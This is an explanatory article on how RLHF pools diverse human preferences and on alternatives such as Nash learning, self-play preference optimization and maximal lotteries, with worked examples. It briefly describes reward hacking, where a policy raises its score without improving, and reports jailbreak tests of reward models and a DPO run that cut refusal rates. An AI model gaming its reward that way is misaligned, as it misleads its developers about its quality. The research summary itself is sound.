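# Adversarial and self-play training as alternatives to a single reward model when human preferences differ

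## How standard RLHF turns many people's choices into one score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its behavior instead of on a measure of success that an engineer specifies in advance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to 2011 work on learning from comparisons between behaviors. Developers of large language models use it to turn systems that only continue a text into assistants that answer questions. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score any answer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well.

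The people who compare answers do not all want the same things, and a single score per answer cannot record their differences. Since 2023, several research groups have proposed methods that train the language model by having it compete against versions of itself or against the model that scores it. People often group these methods together as ways to capture diverse preferences without a scoring model. How well that description fits depends on how standard RLHF handles disagreement.

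### From comparisons to scores

A prompt is the text that a user sends to a language model, and a response is the text that comes back. The model gives each possible response a probability and draws one. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that assigns these probabilities for each prompt. To gather data for RLHF, developers draw two responses to the same prompt and ask a person, called an annotator, which is better. The answer makes a preference pair, which records the winner and the loser but usually not why the annotator chose as they did or how much they cared.

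The usual route from such pairs to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is an assumption about how people choose. Each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ over y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

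Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, compare the scores to the Elo ratings of chess players.

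A reward model is a neural network that outputs r(x, y). Developers often build it from the language model itself, with an extra layer on top that produces one number. They fit it by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the network until the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. In practice the training minimizes the average of

−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

over all the preference pairs. A pair that the network orders wrongly by a wide margin costs a lot, and a pair that it orders rightly by a wide margin costs almost nothing. The annotator appears nowhere in this expression. Comparisons from a thousand people go in as though one person had made them all, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, accordingly describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user.

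Then comes the reinforcement learning. The policy π changes so as to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, on the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy π₀, which is the model as it was before preference training. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Without the penalty, the policy could drift to strange responses on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto the one response with the top score. The best policy under this objective gives each response its probability under π₀ times exp(r(x, y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Small gaps in score can therefore have large effects. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds between two responses by about 20.

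Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned that formula around. If the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the best policy: r(x, y) equals β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That last term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ( β log[π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)] )

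Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits this expression to the preference pairs by adjusting the policy itself, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. It still assumes that each response has a single score. The log ratio in the formula is that score, an implicit reward based on how far training has raised or lowered the response's probability. Rafailov and colleagues themselves call their procedure equivalent to fitting a reparametrized Bradley-Terry model, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) classifies DPO under implicit rewards.

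### What pooling hides

Suppose half of a model's users always want the short answer and the other half always want the long one. Over many comparisons, each answer wins half the time, so the fitted gap in score is zero. The gap would also be zero if nobody cared about length and everyone chose by tossing a coin. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that applies voting theory to AI training, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that no method can distinguish these two populations if each annotator supplies only one comparison. Two comparisons from the same person can be enough under fairly mild conditions, but the usual fit does not take into account who made which choice.

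Uneven splits have the same problem. If 80% of people always choose A and 20% always choose B, the fitted score for A is higher than the score for B by log 4, or about 1.39. The difference is the same if everyone is identical and chooses A four times in five. Training then pushes the policy toward A equally hard in both cases, though in the first case a fifth of the users get the answer they like less every time.

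*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but does not reach the reward model, including who the annotator is and what instruction they were following. Its example is a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This benefits the majority a little but may greatly harm the students who need the grant. The comparisons show how many people preferred each answer but give little information about how much was at stake for them.

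Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect of pooling on real data. In one public dataset, annotators picked the more helpful response in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on the full dataset, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The harmlessness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 3.7% of cases, compared with 52.4% for the helpfulness model and 25.1% for the pooled model. The conflict here is between two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people, but the reward model cannot distinguish the two.

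### Disagreement, cycles and inconsistency

Critics of the single score tend not to distinguish three situations that call for different remedies: people disagree with each other, majority preferences form a cycle (most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A), or individuals make inconsistent choices.

People have heterogeneous preferences when they rank the same responses differently. A single score can still represent the majority's ranking in some of these cases. If 60% of people rank A above B above C and 40% rank them in the opposite order, a reward model can reproduce the majority's order, but its scores won't reflect the preferences of the other 40%. People who disagree about the best response may also agree about which responses are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a study with three annotators for each of 107 prompts, at least two of the three accepted more than one response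 on 79.4% of the prompts. Choosing a single winner for those prompts discards responses that most of the annotators found acceptable.

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. If a third of people rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox. No set of scores can match these majorities, because scores that put A above B and B above C must put A above C. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, leaving ties aside, a reward model can agree with every majority choice if and only if the majorities contain no cycle.

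Estimating how often cycles occur is harder. Liu and colleagues simulated random divisions of a population among the six possible rankings of three responses and found a cycle in about 6% of them. They also proved that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. The proof assumes that people rank responses largely at random, with limits on how much more popular one response can be than another, but real annotators agree more than that. A cycle somewhere in a long list may also be harmless. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth is a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the others.

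Inconsistency occurs within one person's choices, as when someone picks A over B, B over C, and then C over A. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people do this, and Munos and colleagues cite Amos Tversky's 1969 work as an early contribution. Some of what looks like inconsistency may be disagreement between several orderings that are each coherent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that mixing such orderings can produce the circular choices seen in language models, but whether this also holds for people is a separate question.

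A model that predicts which of two responses people prefer, without scoring each one, can represent a cycle of preferences. But it still doesn't represent the people who disagree, because "two thirds prefer A to B" is an average over everyone.

### Pooled scores as a vote count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when people disagree, the reward model's fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, provided that annotators compare evenly sampled pairs. Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, ranks responses by the average share of comparisons each one wins against the others. The rankings match because, at the best fit, the win rate that the scores predict for each response, averaged over its opponents, must equal the win rate in the data. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so both give the same ranking.

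This can overrule a majority. Suppose that 60% of people rank A over B over C and 40% rank B over C over A:

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

A beats each rival head to head, yet B gets the top score. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. A fair defense of this outcome is that B is everyone's first or second choice, while A comes last for two people in five. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favors broad acceptability over narrow majorities, though the usual complaint is that it rewards blandness. RLHF reliably follows the majority only when there are two responses to choose between, despite the common charge that it always does.

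The result assumes an ideal fit, with unlimited comparisons and a score for each response that can be set independently. In practice, many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting. The scores then follow the number of head-to-head contests won, which would put A first. The ranking also depends on which responses are compared. If three close paraphrases of B are added to the table, each version of B wins only 58% of its comparisons, behind A's 60%, though nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues note that because one network must score every response, the fit can even reverse a preference that every annotator shares.

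### Two ideas from games

The alternatives to this procedure draw on two kinds of contest. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent can beat any fixed choice, so the safe strategy is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to language models if the players are policies, the moves are responses, and the payoff is the share of people who prefer one player's response to the other's. (The two shares add up to one instead of zero, but this doesn't affect the strategy.) In the Condorcet example above, a policy that gives A, B and C a third of the time each wins exactly half the time against any opponent, while a policy that always gives A loses two times in three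 to one that always gives C.

The other contest sets a generator against a discriminator. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014 as the generative adversarial network, at first mainly for making images. The generator G turns random noise z into fake examples, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an example is real. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023), which adapts the idea to language models, restates the objective as

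min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real example. The discriminator trains to tell real from fake and the generator trains to fool it. In the ideal case the contest ends when the fakes follow the same distribution as the real examples and the discriminator can only guess. The generator learns to resemble the examples, so people's preferences enter only through the choice of what to put in front of it.

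Four papers apply these ideas to language models, but their stated aims differ. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) wanted a method that handles the circular and irrational preferences that Bradley-Terry scores miss and still runs efficiently on large models. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) wanted to improve a weak model without collecting more human-annotated data. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* aimed to keep a reward model accurate as the policy's responses drift away from the ones people annotated, again without new annotation. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop reward models from giving high scores to unfamiliar kinds of poor responses, and so reduce reward hacking, in which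 a policy raises its score without improving.

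## The case for a policy that no rival policy beats

Annotators compare responses without scoring them. Munos and colleagues argue that training should use those comparisons directly, an approach they named Nash learning from human feedback. They train a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy. To support the approach, they give small worked examples in which a single score per response goes wrong.

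### Three people, three responses and a cycle

In one example, three people rate three responses, and each person picks whichever response they rate higher:

| Response | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| y₂ | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| y₃ | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Each person here has a consistent ranking, but majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle like the earlier one. If a randomly chosen person judges each pair, y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and y₃ beats y₁, each 2/3 of the time.

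Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a win rate of 2/3 requires a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69. So y₁ must score 0.69 above y₂, and y₂ must score 0.69 above y₃. That puts y₁ 1.39 above y₃ and predicts that 80% of people prefer y₁ to y₃, when only 33% do. No other formula in which the higher score means the likelier winner can reproduce the cycle either, because if y₁ scores above y₂ and y₂ above y₃, then y₁ must score above y₃. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. Averaging the people's own ratings also produces a tie, since each response's ratings add up to 15. In practice, noise in the data will break the tie, and whichever response scores highest, two of the three people will prefer the same alternative to it.

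Scores can mislead even without a cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example in which the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and three responses have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69. One policy gives the first response two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time, and averages 0.73. Another always gives the third response and averages 0.69. Yet the second policy wins 50 of 99 comparisons against the first, because a comparison records only which response won, while an average score also depends on the margin. The difference is tiny, and it disappears if a policy can give the second response every time. It can matter when something restricts the choice of policies, as the KL penalty does.

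A third objection is that a reward model's scores depend on which responses went into its training data. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the Bradley-Terry formula can't match people's preferences exactly, changing how often each response appears in the comparisons can change the fitted scores. A preference model instead estimates the share of people who prefer one response to another, which doesn't depend on how often the pair appears. Developers who collect new comparisons as the policy improves could therefore keep adding to one preference model instead of refitting a reward model each round. This advantage is smaller when data is limited, because a preference model is also less accurate on pairs that rarely appear in its training data.

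### The best worst-case win rate

The win rate of one policy against another, P(π ≻ π′), is the probability that a random person prefers the first policy's response when both answer the same random prompt. Nash learning looks for

π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ]

For each candidate policy π, the inner minimum finds the opponent that does best against it. The outer maximum picks the candidate that does best against its strongest opponent.

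The highest win rate a policy can guarantee against every opponent is exactly one half. No policy can guarantee more, because an opponent can always copy it and tie. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, rules out a lower value. It implies that if the first player's best guaranteed win rate is v, the second player has a strategy that holds the first to v, and so secures 1 − v. Both players have the same options, so their best guarantees must be equal, which means v = 1 − v and v is one half.

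A policy that reaches this value is an equilibrium policy, meaning no rival beats it more than half the time. In the three-person cycle, the equilibrium policy is again the even mix of all three responses. This goal is defensive. For example, the even mix only ties with an opponent that always gives y₁, although always giving y₃ would beat that opponent two times in three.

Munos and colleagues also subtract a KL penalty from each player's payoff, much as standard RLHF subtracts one from the reward, and they prove that the penalized game has exactly one equilibrium. No rival beats the equilibrium policy on win rate and penalty combined, but one that strays further from the reference policy may still beat it on win rate alone.

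### One model on both sides

The standard way to find an equilibrium is to train two players against each other. Each uses a no-regret algorithm, which over many rounds does nearly as well on average as the best fixed strategy chosen in hindsight. The players' average strategies then approach an equilibrium. For large language models, this requires keeping two networks in memory, and training two networks against each other is notoriously unstable. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training one player is enough.

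The proof relies on the symmetry of the game. Suppose two players start with the same policy and the same learning algorithm. Each faces an opponent identical to itself, so every response has the same win rate for both players. They therefore make the same update and remain identical throughout training, so a single model can play against itself instead. The average of its policies over training approaches the equilibrium at a rate set by the no-regret algorithm. The theorem doesn't show that the last policy converges, but Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm, Nash-MD, to make it do so.

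To apply the procedure to a language model, the model would generate several responses to a prompt, and the preference model would compare every pair. Each response's reward would be its average win rate against the others. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would then update the model, and the cycle would repeat with fresh responses. The reward for a given response would change as the policy changes, because once a response becomes common, responses that beat it receive higher rewards.

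Swamy and colleagues call their method Self-Play Preference Optimization, or SPO. Wu and colleagues use the same full name for a different algorithm, which they abbreviate as SPPO.

### Cycles with unequal majorities

Swamy and colleagues tested their method on a game with three responses and three groups of people, who make up shares a, b and c of the population. The first group prefers response 2 to response 3, the second prefers 3 to 1, and the third prefers 1 to 2. Each group is indifferent about the other two pairs. The table shows the margin for each contest, meaning the share of people who prefer the row's response minus the share who prefer the column's:

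| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0 | c | −b |
| Response 2 | −c | 0 | a |
| Response 3 | b | −a | 0 |

The equilibrium policy gives responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities proportional to (a, b, c). Against an opponent that always gives response 1, for example, its average margin is proportional to b × (−c) + c × b, which is zero. The terms also cancel against opponents that always give response 2 or response 3, so no opponent can beat this policy on average.

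With three equal groups, every margin is 1/3. If indifferent people toss a coin, the preferred response in each pair wins 2/3 of the time, as in the three-person example. The equilibrium again gives each response a third of the time.

Suppose response 1 beats response 2 60% of the time, 2 beats 3 75% of the time, and 3 beats 1 65% of the time. The equilibrium policy gives response 1 50% of the time, response 2 30% and response 3 20%. Against an opponent that always gives response 2, it wins 0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 25% = 50% of the time. Response 1 gets the most weight because it is the only one that beats response 2, and its wins must make up for response 3's heavy losses to response 2. A reward model would favor response 2, which has the best average win rate against the other two (57.5%), even though it loses to response 1.

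These probabilities match the sizes of the groups, but each group's share goes to the response it has no opinion about. For example, half of the population cares only about getting response 2 instead of response 3, but the policy gives response 1 half the time. Munos and colleagues use a relabeled version of this game to argue that the equilibrium reflects the diversity of people's preferences, with one response for each type of person. The nearly equal split in their example spreads probability widely, but it doesn't give each type its preferred response in proportion to its size.

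Their point about stability is stronger. If one group makes up 30.3% of the population and the other two 34.8% each, the equilibrium probabilities are 30.3%, 34.8% and 34.8%, and they shift smoothly as the groups grow or shrink. Without a KL penalty, standard RLHF puts all the probability on one response and switches to another as soon as the smallest group becomes slightly larger than the rest.

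This stability depends on a cycle. Swamy and colleagues motivate their method partly with a population split evenly between two responses, where a small error in the reward model can make the policy choose one response almost every time and leave half the people dissatisfied. But in that case every policy ties with every other, so the equilibrium doesn't require a 50–50 mix. If the preference model mistakenly gives one response a win rate of 51%, the unpenalized equilibrium policy always gives that response, just as standard RLHF would.

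### Experiments with simulated preferences

Swamy and colleagues tested the three-response game by training a small neural network to choose among the three options under a range of group sizes. They compared SPO with the same reinforcement learning algorithm guided by a reward model, and reported how often the network chose each option over a full run of 50 million steps. SPO came very close to the exact equilibrium throughout, while the reward-model version always ended up near a single option.

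The reward-model version was a reasonable baseline. It kept collecting new comparisons and updating its scores during training, so in principle it could have tracked the equilibrium as SPO does. But training became unstable when the researchers updated the scores more often, and the policy settled early on an arbitrary option when they updated them less often.

They then tested a simulated four-legged robot on a flat plane. A programmed rule compared two runs by where the robot finished. Most of the comparison depended on direction. Each run lost to those that ended in a 45-degree slice just ahead of it, so the directions formed a continuous cycle. The rest rewarded distance from the start, up to a threshold of 10. The researchers couldn't compute the exact equilibrium, but by symmetry it should spread evenly over all directions and avoid the center. During training, the robot's finishing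 point swept out full circles with a radius of about 10. The policy kept moving from one direction to the next, but its average over training was spread evenly, as expected from the theorem.

The remaining experiments used standard simulated control tasks with no cycle built in, where a reward model might be expected to do well:

| Programmed preference | Result for SPO against the reward model |
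|---|---|
| The run with the higher true reward always wins | Matched or learned faster |
| The same, with some choices flipped at random | Similar on some tasks, noticeably worse on others |
| High reward overall, but a cap on reward in the last quarter of the run | Consistently learned to exploit the earlier part of the run, where the reward model often struggled |

In the first setting, SPO also used fewer comparisons, about 1 million compared with 2.5 million. The second result is the biggest problem for SPO, because the random flips simulated disagreement among annotators. A reward model averages over many noisy choices, and this version of SPO did not train a model that could do the same. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a learned preference model might close the gap. In the third setting, the reward model scored each moment of a run regardless of when it happened, so it could not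 represent a rule that applies only near the end.

All of these preferences came from programmed rules, and none of the tasks involved a language model. The experiments show that self-play can find an equilibrium in a small cyclic game, and that learning without a reward model needn't be slower when comparisons are accurate and easy to obtain.

### A majority favorite that the scores miss

Cycles may be rare, so the case for an equilibrium policy is stronger if it also helps when the majority has a clear favorite. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same five-person population as the earlier Borda count example, with colors in place of letters. Two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green.

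The reward model favors the option with the best average win rate, which here is red, with 70% to blue's 60%. But three of the five people prefer blue to either rival, which makes blue the Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium policy always answers "blue".

Green changes the result because all five people rank it below red, which raises red's average. Without green, blue beats red three to two, and a reward model scores blue higher. Adding green, which nobody ranks first, therefore reverses the reward model's choice between red and blue. Voting theorists call this a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the choice between two options should depend only on how people rank those two. The equilibrium policy answers "blue" with or without green, but that does not settle whether blue is the better answer for these five people.

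Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this with Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, which they prompted to name its favorite color. Each dataset contained 2,048 simulated comparisons. For each comparison, they drew two colors at random, drew a person from the population and recorded which color that person chose. They trained one copy of the model on a reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and another copy with SPO.

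| Population | PPO with a reward model | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Five people, three colors | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The same people, red and blue only | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Three people in a cycle | Always green | About a third each |

The first two rows match the theory's predictions and show that the reversal also occurs in a real language model when it has only three one-word answers to choose from. The last row is harder to interpret because the two methods trained under different conditions. SPO trained for 30 epochs and PPO for 4. SPO also had a stronger incentive to explore, and the researchers made 10% of each of its batches an even sample of the three colors. The KL penalty was zero for both. Some of PPO's collapse onto green may come from these settings, though equal scores don't reward a policy for staying evenly spread. SPO also took its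 win rates from a table of the simulated votes, so the experiment did not test whether a learned preference model would be accurate enough.

### From voting by lottery to language models

The "maximal lottery" in the paper's title comes from voting theory, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for choosing among the alternatives. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Kreweras's work in the 1960s and credit Peter Fishburn with developing it systematically. In *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* (1984), Fishburn used ballots to build a lottery that is "socially as preferred as every other lottery", then drew the winner from it. The procedure always picks a consensus majority alternative if there is one, and it never picks an alternative if there is another that every voter prefers to it.

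Voters may not like choosing a government at random, but a language model already draws its responses that way, so an equilibrium policy can serve as the lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the goal of Nash learning is a maximal lottery, provided that a tie in someone's preferences counts as half a win for each side. That condition holds if indifferent annotators choose at random, but not if they tend to pick whichever response they see first, so developers need to vary the order.

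Maximal lotteries also have an axiomatic justification. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) consider two kinds of consistency. The first requires that if two groups of voters separately arrive at the same result, combining the groups doesn't change it. The second requires that an option doesn't gain or lose because there are several versions of it. No rule that excludes chance can satisfy both, and maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that does. For AI developers, the first property would mean that two preference datasets with the same equilibrium policy can be pooled without changing it. The second addresses paraphrases, which can change a reward model's ranking. But Halpern and colleagues caution that this protection covers only exact copies. Near-copies, which language models tend to produce, can change a maximal lottery however similar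 they are.

Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, distinguish maximal lotteries that use the size of each majority from those that record only which side won. In the unequal game above, with group shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, a version that ignores the size of majorities would give each response a third of the time. Nash learning uses these sizes, so its equilibrium depends on how accurately the preference model estimates them.

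The idea came into machine learning through work on web search. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) studied systems that learn from comparisons between two options, such as two ways of ranking search results. Earlier methods mostly assumed that one option, called the Condorcet winner, beats all the others. Dudík and colleagues replaced it with a randomized policy that beats or ties every rival, which they named the von Neumann winner. They extended it to cases where the best choice depends on context, such as the user's query, much as a language model's response depends on its prompt.

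They also tested how often the older assumption, that a Condorcet winner exists, holds. Using 136 ranking functions from a public search dataset and simulated clicks, they found that the chance of a Condorcet winner dropped quickly as they compared more functions. In more than a million sampled games, no von Neumann winner put probability on more than five options, and the vast majority put it on one or three. This eases the worry that an equilibrium would spread its probability over a huge number of options, including poor ones.

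A language model can choose among far more than 136 responses, so a single response that beats all the others seems unlikely. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that the model doesn't need one. There is always a smallest group of responses, called the Smith set, in which every member beats every response outside it. A maximal lottery chooses only from this set, which might be a collection of good summaries if the prompt asks for a summary of the French Revolution. But if cycles connect good responses to bad ones, the Smith set can include nearly every response, and membership is then little evidence of quality.

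## Self-Play Preference Optimization step by step

With three responses and a table of votes, the equilibrium policy is simple enough to work out on paper. A language model has far too many possible responses for that, so its developers have to approach the equilibrium by sampling. Wu and colleagues designed Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) to do this without a reinforcement learning loop. As in Swamy and colleagues' SPO, each response gets a win rate against the model's other responses. SPPO converts that win rate into a target for how much the response's probability should rise or fall, then trains the model to match these targets by regression.

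### From multiplicative weights to a squared loss

SPPO starts from the multiplicative-weights update, a no-regret algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire applied to repeated games in 1999. In each round t, every response's probability changes according to its win rate against the current policy:

πₜ₊₁(y|x) = πₜ(y|x) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ | x)) / Zₜ(x)

Here P(y ≻ πₜ | x) is the chance that a person prefers response y to one drawn from the current policy πₜ. The step size η is positive, and a larger η changes the policy more in each round. Zₜ(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

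Nobody can compute that sum for a language model. DPO cancels a similar term, which Rafailov and colleagues call expensive to estimate, by working with pairs. SPPO treats each response separately, so it needs another way out. Taking logs of both sides gives

log[πₜ₊₁(y|x) / πₜ(y|x)] = η · P(y ≻ πₜ | x) − log Zₜ(x)

Wu and colleagues replace log Zₜ(x) with η/2 because a policy's responses have an average win rate of exactly one half against the policy itself. If every response had a win rate of one half, log Zₜ(x) would be exactly η/2. When win rates vary, log Zₜ(x) is higher, by roughly η² times half their variance if η is small.

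With that replacement, the right-hand side becomes η(P − ½), which is easy to estimate. SPPO trains the new policy π to minimize the average of

[ log(π(y|x) / πₜ(y|x)) − η · (P(y ≻ πₜ | x) − ½) ]²

A response that wins 60% of the time has a target of 0.1η, so its probability should rise. One that wins 40% of the time has a target of −0.1η, and one that wins half the time should stay where it is. The formula contains no score that has to put all responses in order, which is why it can cope with cycles. (The same loss also follows from the theory of imitation learning, as *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) shows.)

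Wu and colleagues prove that if each round's fit is exact and η is proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, then the average of the policies approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T. Like Swamy and colleagues' theorem, the proof doesn't cover the last policy, which is the one developers normally keep.

### One update by hand

Take the three-person cycle again, in which y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁ two times in three. Suppose the current policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and η is 1. The win rate of y₁ against this policy is

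0.5 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.517

because it ties with itself, usually beats y₂ and usually loses to y₃. The other two follow in the same way:

| Response | Current probability | Win rate | Target for the log ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.500 | 0.517 | +0.017 | 0.508 |
| y₂ | 0.300 | 0.450 | −0.050 | 0.285 |
| y₃ | 0.200 | 0.533 | +0.033 | 0.207 |

The last column comes from the exact update, which multiplies the current probabilities by exp(0.517), exp(0.450) and exp(0.533), then divides each product by their sum, 1.6496. The log of that sum is 0.5006, so replacing it with η/2 = 0.5 makes almost no difference here.

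The equilibrium of this game is the even mix, but the update raises y₁'s probability, which is already one half. y₁ gains because its win rate is above one half whenever y₂ is more common than y₃, no matter how common y₁ itself is. The update therefore moves the policy slightly further from the even mix. As y₃ grows and y₂ shrinks, y₁ will start to lose probability, and the policy will circle the equilibrium instead of moving straight toward it.

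### The algorithm

In the version for language models, each round goes as follows:

1. The current model πₜ generates K responses to each prompt. Wu and colleagues used K = 5.
2. A preference model compares the responses in pairs and gives the probability that each one beats each of the others.
3. For every response, the program averages these probabilities over all K responses, counting a half for the response against itself. This average is the estimated win rate against πₜ.
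4. The program keeps the response that the preference model rates highest and the one it rates lowest, along with their estimated win rates, and discards the other three.
5. Starting from πₜ, the model trains to minimize the squared loss on the responses that remain.
6. The trained model becomes πₜ₊₁. In the next round it generates the responses and also serves as the opponent.

The opponent in this form of self-play is a sample of the model's own responses. With five responses, the estimated win rate can't exceed 0.9, because even a response that always beats the other four is also compared with itself, which counts as a tie.

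Step 6 also changes the reference model. Unlike standard RLHF, SPPO measures each round's changes from the previous round's model, so no term in the loss keeps the policy close to the initial model.

The largest departure from the theory is the size of η. Wu and colleagues list η = 1,000 for one of their later models in the training settings they published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In the worked example, an exact update with that value would give y₃ more than 99.9999% of the probability after one round. The shortcut of replacing log Z with η/2 also becomes inaccurate, because log Z is about 532 and η/2 is 500, so SPPO's target would raise the probability of y₁ when the exact update would lower it.

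In practice the model never gets near such targets. A log ratio of 400, the highest that five samples allow, would multiply a response's probability by e⁴⁰⁰, and training at a low learning rate ends long before that. While the log ratios are still small compared with the targets, the loss pushes each response's probability up or down with a strength proportional to its win rate minus one half. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would do much the same with the win rate as its reward. So η probably acts mostly as a scaling factor, and three rounds of SPPO are more like a few steps in a sensible direction than the procedure in the theorem.

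### What DPO and IPO leave open

The closest relatives of SPPO are DPO and identity preference optimization (IPO), a method that Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed as a way to avoid the Bradley-Terry model. Let w be the log ratio for the winning response, meaning the log of its new probability divided by its probability under the reference policy, and let l be the same quantity for the losing response. The losses for one pair are:

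| Method | Loss for one pair |
|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β(w − l)) |
| IPO | (w − l − 1/(2τ))² |
| SPPO | (w − η(P_w − ½))² + (l − η(P_l − ½))² |

τ in IPO plays the same role as β in DPO. P_w and P_l are the two responses' estimated win rates against the current policy. The DPO and IPO losses depend only on the gap w − l, while SPPO sets a separate target for each response.

Suppose training raises the winner's log ratio to 0.5 and lowers the loser's to −0.5, a gap of 1. If training instead lowers the winner's log ratio to −1 and the loser's to −2, the gap is still 1, so the DPO and IPO losses are unchanged, although the winner is now 63% less likely than before training. With targets of 0.5 and −0.5, the SPPO loss is 0 in the first case and 4.5 in the second.

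*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that DPO's loss approaches its minimum as the loser's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the winner's. IPO avoids this extreme by aiming for a finite gap, but *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO also controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities without keeping either one near its original value.

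Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed this in real models in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained three small models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers, and the preferred word's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 at some point in training. It also fell with IPO. Sometimes the lost probability went to a harmless variant of the same word, but when they trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never", it often went to "Yes". In a larger test, they used DPO to train Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

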